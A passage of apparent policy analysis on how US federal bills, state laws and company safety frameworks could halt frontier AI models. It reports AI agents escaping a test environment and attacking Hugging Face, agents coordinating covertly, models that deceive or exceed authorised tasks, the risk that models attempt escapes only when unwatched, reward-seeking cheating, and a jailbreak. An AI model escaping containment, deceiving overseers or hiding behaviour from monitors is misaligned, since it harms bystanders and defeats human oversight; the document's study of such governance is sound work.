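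The same approach can extend to research, which European authorities have little power to stop. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptographic methods.

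The two companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but announced no pause. They had restricted access to the findings, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The agency appears to have got part of what it reportedly wanted. The government can make such a request quickly and confidentially, even about work inside a laboratory that no halt order clearly covers. But the request depends on the company's cooperation, and outsiders may never learn what the government asked for or whether it had good reason.

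### What would get a model stopped?

The government can evidently halt a hosted model without an AI statute, at least when the company would rather comply than test the law in court. Other developers cannot tell from the case when the government would do so again.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Joseph Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two tests that Commerce could have used. Under an incremental-risk test, Commerce would restrict a model only if it gave adversaries something they could not already get elsewhere. If Anthropic's results are right, Kimi could do the same things as the jailbroken model, so the reported jailbreak would not have justified a restriction under this test. Under a capability-based test, Commerce would restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if other models had it too. Fable could be restricted under that test, as could nearly every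 other leading model.

Hoefer sees merit in both the incremental test and the capability-based test. Restricting a capability that is available everywhere harms American companies and achieves little, but a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act after the capability has spread. He also points out that the incremental test is much harder to apply, since officials would need current knowledge of models worldwide. A busy agency will tend towards the capability-based test for that reason alone.

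CAISI already tests leading models before release, so the government has some of the expertise it needs. But when Hoefer wrote, no published rule connected a test result to a restriction. Mayer Brown suggests one way to create such a rule under existing law. BIS keeps a temporary category on its control list for items it has not yet classified, and it could use that category to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Every developer could then check its own models for those features.

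On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. After the controls ended, Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's public explanation that his department had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A developer preparing its next release could not tell from this which abilities or safeguard flaws would lead Commerce to send another letter.

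## What would the shutdown bills in the US Congress require?

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable, members of the House introduced two bills that would create a statutory power to halt AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before anything went wrong, if the danger were great enough. Congress has not passed either bill. Other bills would require federal testing before release or ban the most advanced AI.

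### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, which probably excludes a developer that only publishes weights for download. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

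Companies that build products on someone else's model can also meet these conditions. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Monique Bhargava says this makes the bill broader than the state AI safety laws, though she expects the revenue threshold to exclude nearly everyone except major developers.

The revenue test can exempt a new company during its first year of sales. A start-up that released its first model in March 2027 and earned $3 billion from it by December would have no duties under the bill until January 2028, because it earned nothing in 2026.

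A company that already qualified through an older model would arguably have to be able to shut down its new models as well, because the duties apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The company could reply that the $500 million must come from the same system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that would run the scheme, could settle the point when it updates the definitions by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

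### The duties and the emergency order

A covered company would have to be able to do anything from suspending a single account to turning off the whole system. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. These include slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Hospitals and power companies would need that last measure most. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the bill would establish this graduated response, but the bill's text only requires CISA to consider it.

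The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry out the order, notify users and keep the model's weights and operating records. CISA would check compliance by audit or inspection. Because the company would keep the weights, it could bring the model back later, which Everalbum could not do after the FTC made it delete its models.

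A company that petitioned against the order at the end of its 48 hours would have an answer, or a refusal by default, within seven days of the order. It would then have at least 53 of the original 60 days left to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The order would stay in force during that time unless the court used its ordinary power to suspend it.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so a company that had repaired its model could still be waiting months later for the Secretary to lift the order. This is probably the worst flaw in the procedure. California's DMV, by comparison, must lift a restriction once the company has dealt with the problem.

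### Testing the bill on two events

The list of covered incidents includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover an agent that cheats on an ordinary programming task to get a better score. It would be disproportionate for the Secretary to shut a model down for that, but the company would have to report it within 15 days, and a large developer might have to file thousands of such reports.

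The definition may nevertheless miss the event that helped prompt the bill. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that it happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. The agents ran on a combination of OpenAI's GPT and an unreleased model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

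Lieu's office says the bill addresses this breach, but the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. The government could reasonably answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company's computers have left that environment. OpenAI could respond that the bill does not define "other structured testing", and that the whole evaluation qualifies wherever the agents went. It could also argue that the agents' goal was not unintended, since their instructions in the test were to break into things. METR's finding about the agents' motive would help the government on that point.

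Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill concerns systems offered to third parties, and one of these models was unreleased. This difficulty matters less if a company's older models are enough to bring it under the bill. The testing exception is a more serious problem, which the sponsors could fix by limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

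The jailbreak behind the June order fits the list even less well. Fable had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had reported deaths or damage. The government could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, although the definition's examples describe a system that breaks its instructions by itself, and Fable did what people asked. Those people were researchers looking for flaws, and their work comes close to the bill's definition of red-teaming.

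Lieu's office complains that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. Commerce would probably still have needed that law even if the AI Kill Switch Act had been in force.

### The price of defying an order

The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a fine of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. The government would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposed either. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days in June. Defying an order for that long would cost at most:

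19 days × $20 million = $380 million

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum fine would be 3.8 percent of that. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $109 million a day, so if one model brought in more than about 18 percent of it, withdrawing the model would lose the company more revenue than it would pay in fines for leaving it on. Revenue overstates what the company would gain, because running a model is expensive and OpenAI made a large loss that quarter. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, and ignoring a court order is far riskier than paying a fine.

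The smallest company the bill covers has annual revenue of $500 million and takes in $20 million in about 15 days. A flat maximum therefore deters smaller companies much more than the largest ones. The EU's daily penalties avoid this problem because they are a percentage of revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act

The other House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes from a group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to any company that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever its revenue. Commerce could therefore halt an unreleased model or even a training run, which the European Commission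 has no clear power to do.

Commerce could act before an incident occurs, but it would have to show a catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

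During the Hugging Face breach, Commerce could have argued that agents already attacking one company might do far worse to the next. That argument would have been hard to maintain once OpenAI had stopped them. Either way, the developer would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours, and that duty has no general exception for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, warns that a laboratory can reduce such reports by training a model either not to attempt escapes or to attempt them only when nobody is watching.

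The outcome for the Fable jailbreak would have depended on what Commerce compared the model with. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which resembles Hoefer's incremental-risk test. Anthropic could have pointed out that other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities. But the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information doesn't cover information that people can get only from other foundation models. Commerce could have used that wording to argue that a rival chatbot's answers make no difference.

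The two halt powers differ in most other respects as well:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | A catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| Training and internal use | Doubtful | Included |
| Length of a halt | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
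| Review by a court | Available for 60 days after the order | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Maximum penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The FRONTIER Act's rules on ending a halt are much better. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce must lift the order when the company meets those conditions or the risk has passed. Each 90-day renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

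Its rules on court review are worse. Commerce would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and Commerce would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, so a company that used all its time might wait until day 40 for a decision. The government would bear the burden of proof. The provisional order would lapse by day 45, and unless Commerce replaced it with a final order, no court could consider whether the evidence had justified the provisional one. A halt as long as the one in June could therefore begin and end without that review.

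The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent another order like the one against Anthropic, though a future Commerce Secretary could try to avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military will use the model. The clause covers any action whose purpose or effect is to limit a model on these grounds, so it might apply to informal requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6. But a developer that has agreed to a request is unlikely to sue over it.

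The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get anyone's approval before release. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

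Under the bill, safeguards are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the expected-harm test without a ceiling. It applies to each model separately, so the bill does not limit the combined risk from many models.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill on more practical grounds. Nearly all the work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the bill creates this position in one line of its definitions and gives it no budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for similar work. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power would escape the rules. Congress can easily fix these gaps. If the bill passes unchanged, Commerce may have too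 few experts to judge when to use its authority to stop a model.

### Testing or permission before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar a developer from deploying an advanced AI system unless it took part in a federal testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the developer would only have to take part and supply what the department asked for. The bill does not let the department refuse a system that does badly, so deployment would not require its approval. The test results would help Congress design permanent rules.

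A real refusal power appeared in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, from the Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The procedure had four steps:

1. The office designs a test of whether a model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat than it would be without such a model.
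2. The developer runs the test and sends in the results.
3. The office may review them, within 90 days, using a standard scoring guide.
4. If the developer has not sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, the office may prohibit deployment.

The office would have had to notify the developer of a prohibition within five days of finishing the review, explain its reasons, and consider a request for another review. The developer could also have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

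This is a workable way to decide what to test a general-purpose model for. The senators chose a few dangers and compared the model with what people could do without one, so the office would not have had to judge every possible use. But the office could not have required tests for other dangers, including loss of control. "Deploy" meant giving outsiders access, so a developer could still have used a model internally after it failed. That is a serious omission, because the Hugging Face breach began with internal use.

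### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. As in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the prohibition would be written into the law itself.

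The bill's reach then depends on how it defines the AI it bans. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. A narrower list of traits would answer that objection but make it easier for a developer to build AI just outside the ban. Casar has since named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would cover work inside the laboratory, so an authority could enforce it only with access to the developer's research.

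### Would federal law replace state law?

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws. A federal law may set minimum requirements and let states impose stricter ones, or it may forbid stricter state rules. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to restrict state regulation of AI. Lieu's office replied that only Congress could establish a national framework that pre-empts state law.

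The dispute has continued through each version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

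The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but its pre-emption of state law would have no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States would keep their general laws, such as consumer protection, and their rules on how people and businesses use AI.

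The part on audits also covers any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. States therefore could not require such approval, even though the federal bill does not require it. A state law that let an official halt a model after an incident might survive, because it would not clearly fall under disclosure, audits or reporting.

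The sponsors say in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that they want to spare developers fifty different sets of rules. That is a good reason to standardise forms and reporting deadlines, but a weaker one for preventing states from requiring approval when no federal agency would do so.

On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of her bill, under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law would. Broadband Breakfast reports that she has not yet published matching bill text. The AI Kill Switch Act would not override state safety laws, but it would exempt companies' confidential filings from state freedom-of-information laws.

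### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that developers with reliable controls will win customers. In Bhargava's experience, some companies already ask AI vendors for similar abilities in their contracts, which supports Beall's claim. But customers negotiate to protect themselves, and a contract would have done little for Hugging Face, which was a bystander to OpenAI's test.

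Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll asked only about having that capability, so it is poor evidence that voters want the government to decide when a company must shut a system down.

That division has already produced a rival bill. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but let the companies control it, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, defended Paul, arguing that the bill carried risks and that Congress needed to understand AI regulation better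 first.

Bhargava also expects some opposition to Lieu's bill, mainly because shutdown functions are costly to build and existing systems may lack them. Cost seems to be a minor obstacle for hosted models, since Anthropic disabled two of them within hours in June. Companies would have more trouble with milder measures, such as disabling one capability while leaving the rest of a model running.

| Bill | Main design | Status in early December 2026 |
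|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and halt order | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Halt order, audits and reporting | In House committees, with a revised text expected |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Shutdown capability only | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory testing before release | Not passed |
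| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibition and pause | Not passed |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Refusal power before release | Expired in January 2025 |

*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties told the Associated Press in September that they expected none of the AI bills to advance. Lieu still wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

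Lieu will have more influence in that Congress because he will chair the House Democratic caucus, and his party expects to control the House. He also plans to publish a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's federal standards would be a minimum, so states could adopt stricter rules.

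## Do state laws and company safety plans oblige developers to stop?

While Congress debates its bills, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. These laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None of them bars the release of a model because it is dangerous, or requires a developer to be able to shut one down. A developer therefore has to stop only if it has committed to do so, for example in its safety framework. Lawmakers in California and New York passed stricter rules, but the governors rejected them.

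### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The duty did not cover copies on other people's computers, so it would not have kept a company from publishing its model's weights.

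Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off the machines on which a major customer trained or ran its models. This would have helped if the developer could not or would not act. No official could have ordered either kind of shutdown directly. The developer would have had to write down the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and the Attorney General would have had to ask a court for an injunction.

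SB 1047 also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The prohibition also covered internal deployment, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

This was a duty to stop rather than a requirement to get approval. The developer would have judged first whether a risk was unreasonable, and would have had up to 30 days after release to submit its statement of compliance. If the Attorney General disagreed and a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

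Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he mentioned neither the shutdown duty nor the bar on release. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

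The point about small models is correct, but it supports covering more models, not exempting the large ones. The law that Newsom signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The two differ most in what they require of developers above that threshold.

### What the states enacted instead

The main duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework on ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The office can pass incident reports on to other authorities,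 but SB 53 does not let it order a company to do anything. The law provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025 with the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. The bill barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from crimes that a model committed by itself. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing. The bill did not require a shutdown capability, but the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

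Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so its bar on release was apparently in force for about a week that March.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the entire text with one modelled on SB 53. The amendment removed the bar on release and the injunction, and "deploy" no longer includes a company's own use. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

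The new text includes a filing requirement that resembles a licence, but the regulator has no stated power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and includes nothing about safety. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

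Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its similar filing rule takes effect in January 2027. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later, as do annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audits as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied but cannot delay a release. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

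| Text | Bars a dangerous release? | Requires a shutdown capability? | What the Attorney General can seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Injunction, damages, and fines tied to training cost |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in 2025 | Yes | No | Injunction, and up to $10 million, then $30 million |
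| RAISE Act, as it applies from January 2027 | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (main duties from January 2028) | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Can a developer delete its own stopping condition?

All three laws require a developer to comply with its own framework, so ignoring a stopping condition in that framework is unlawful. But none of the laws requires the framework to include a stopping condition. A developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards, and it can do that without naming any test result that would make it withhold a model.

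Suppose a company's framework promises not to release a model if more than 1 in 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeed. In tests of its new model, 4 in 100 succeed. The company can hold the model back and improve the safeguards, or it can release the model anyway and risk a fine from California of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged $1 million about every 13 minutes.

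The company's other option is to raise its limit to 5 in 100 and release the model. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. New York and Illinois have the same rule. Deleting a stopping condition therefore appears lawful, even when the developer does it because a model has just failed the test.

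The Attorney General could argue that the old limit binds the company until the new one is public, but the 30-day allowance makes that argument difficult. The Attorney General would have a stronger claim if the company kept advertising the old limit in the meantime, because all three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The company must also summarise the results of its risk assessments by the day of release. Together, these rules would make it hard for the company to weaken its framework in secret, though it could still do so openly.

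These rules also give a cautious developer a reason to write a vague framework, because it could easily breach a precise limit but would find it almost impossible to breach a general statement that it weighs the risks carefully. New York tries to limit this by requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail", but a detailed account of how a company makes decisions may not commit it to any particular decision.

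The California Legislature acknowledged this choice, declaring that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and they give an employee who sees a model released in breach of the framework a specific violation to report. If a company weakens a limit and the model later injures someone, the victim's lawyers could use the change and the company's reasons for it as evidence of carelessness. All of this gives developers more reason to stop but leaves the decision to them.

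### What the companies promised

The frameworks began as voluntary documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

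That is a stopping condition for both development and release. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments contain no penalty. When the three states turned the voluntary frameworks into legal duties, they kept the thresholds and safeguards but left out the promise not to proceed. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice do make a similar promise.

Anthropic had promised even earlier, in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety measures they needed. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,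 told the magazine that stopping training while the company's competitors carried on would help nobody. Anthropic also said that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

SB 53 was already in force, but it would have been hard to use against this change. Anthropic had published a separate framework to comply with the law and described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. A developer can thus make its most demanding promises in one document and its legally enforceable ones in another. The ban on misleading statements covers both documents, but the fine for failing to follow a framework may apply only to the second.

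OpenAI sets out its stopping conditions in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2023 version, the company would release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In the 2025 version, the conditions depend on the model's capabilities. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for that level.

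In August 2026 OpenAI kept developing its Astra model under tighter security, even though the model's cyber abilities might have been "Critical". This was consistent with the 2025 wording if the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

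Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) was looser from the start. If a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause deployment or development or adopt additional protocols. In early 2025, the company added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. The September 2025 version requires a review of the safety case before the company externally launches a model that has reached a critical capability level, and an internal body decides whether the case is adequate.

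All three companies have therefore made some of their restraint depend on what competitors do. This is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers, and the public may be no safer if a less careful rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. The same reasons support a rule that binds every developer, as the release bars in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have done. A law that holds each company to its own framework does not reduce the competitive pressure to weaken that framework.

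### Evidence that the plans bind

The best evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved the model after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, confirmed the reason. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

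This was a costly decision about a nearly finished product, and no authority is known to have ordered it. It shows that a developer's internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a written framework can, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the company in September, and the White House was about to sign an agreement with the leading developers. The stop was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

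Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

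The models in the report had not been released, which may suggest that the release conditions work, but they were still running inside the companies, where staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models permanently. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A stopping condition that applies only to release would not address that danger. Under SB 53, the state would receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited most internal uses of a model if the risk was unreasonable.

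On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire the auditors who might be expected to check them.

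The companies would have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. An auditor could make it harder for a company to overlook its own stopping condition or reinterpret it after a bad test result. But the commitments are voluntary, so missing a deadline would not in itself break any law. An auditor hired by a company also cannot block a model's release unless the company has agreed to that.

### California's suit against OpenAI

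On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and asked a court to restrain the company's conduct. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

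According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants OpenAI ordered to end the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the violations. He also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, but none of these measures would take a particular model out of service.

An order to remove the nuisance could still stop an activity. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves safeguards off its experimental models, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. If he proves this, a judge could forbid such tests until OpenAI isolates them properly. None of the three state AI laws allows an official to order a halt to internal work like this.

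Part of the case concerns public disclosure. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control over agents in its tests but had made only 27 public. The company allegedly learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face itself. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

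SB 53 alone would have given Bonta a weaker case. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the breach. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Even a clear violation would lead to a fine, not an injunction.

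The older Unfair Competition Law may fill that gap, because courts can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice. A developer that released a model in violation of its own framework would breach SB 53, and the Attorney General could probably use the older law to ask a court for an order against the release. This would not help if the developer had first deleted the stopping condition from its framework. It would also be slower than action by regulators who can act on a preliminary finding. Bonta filed his suit almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and he still has to persuade a judge.

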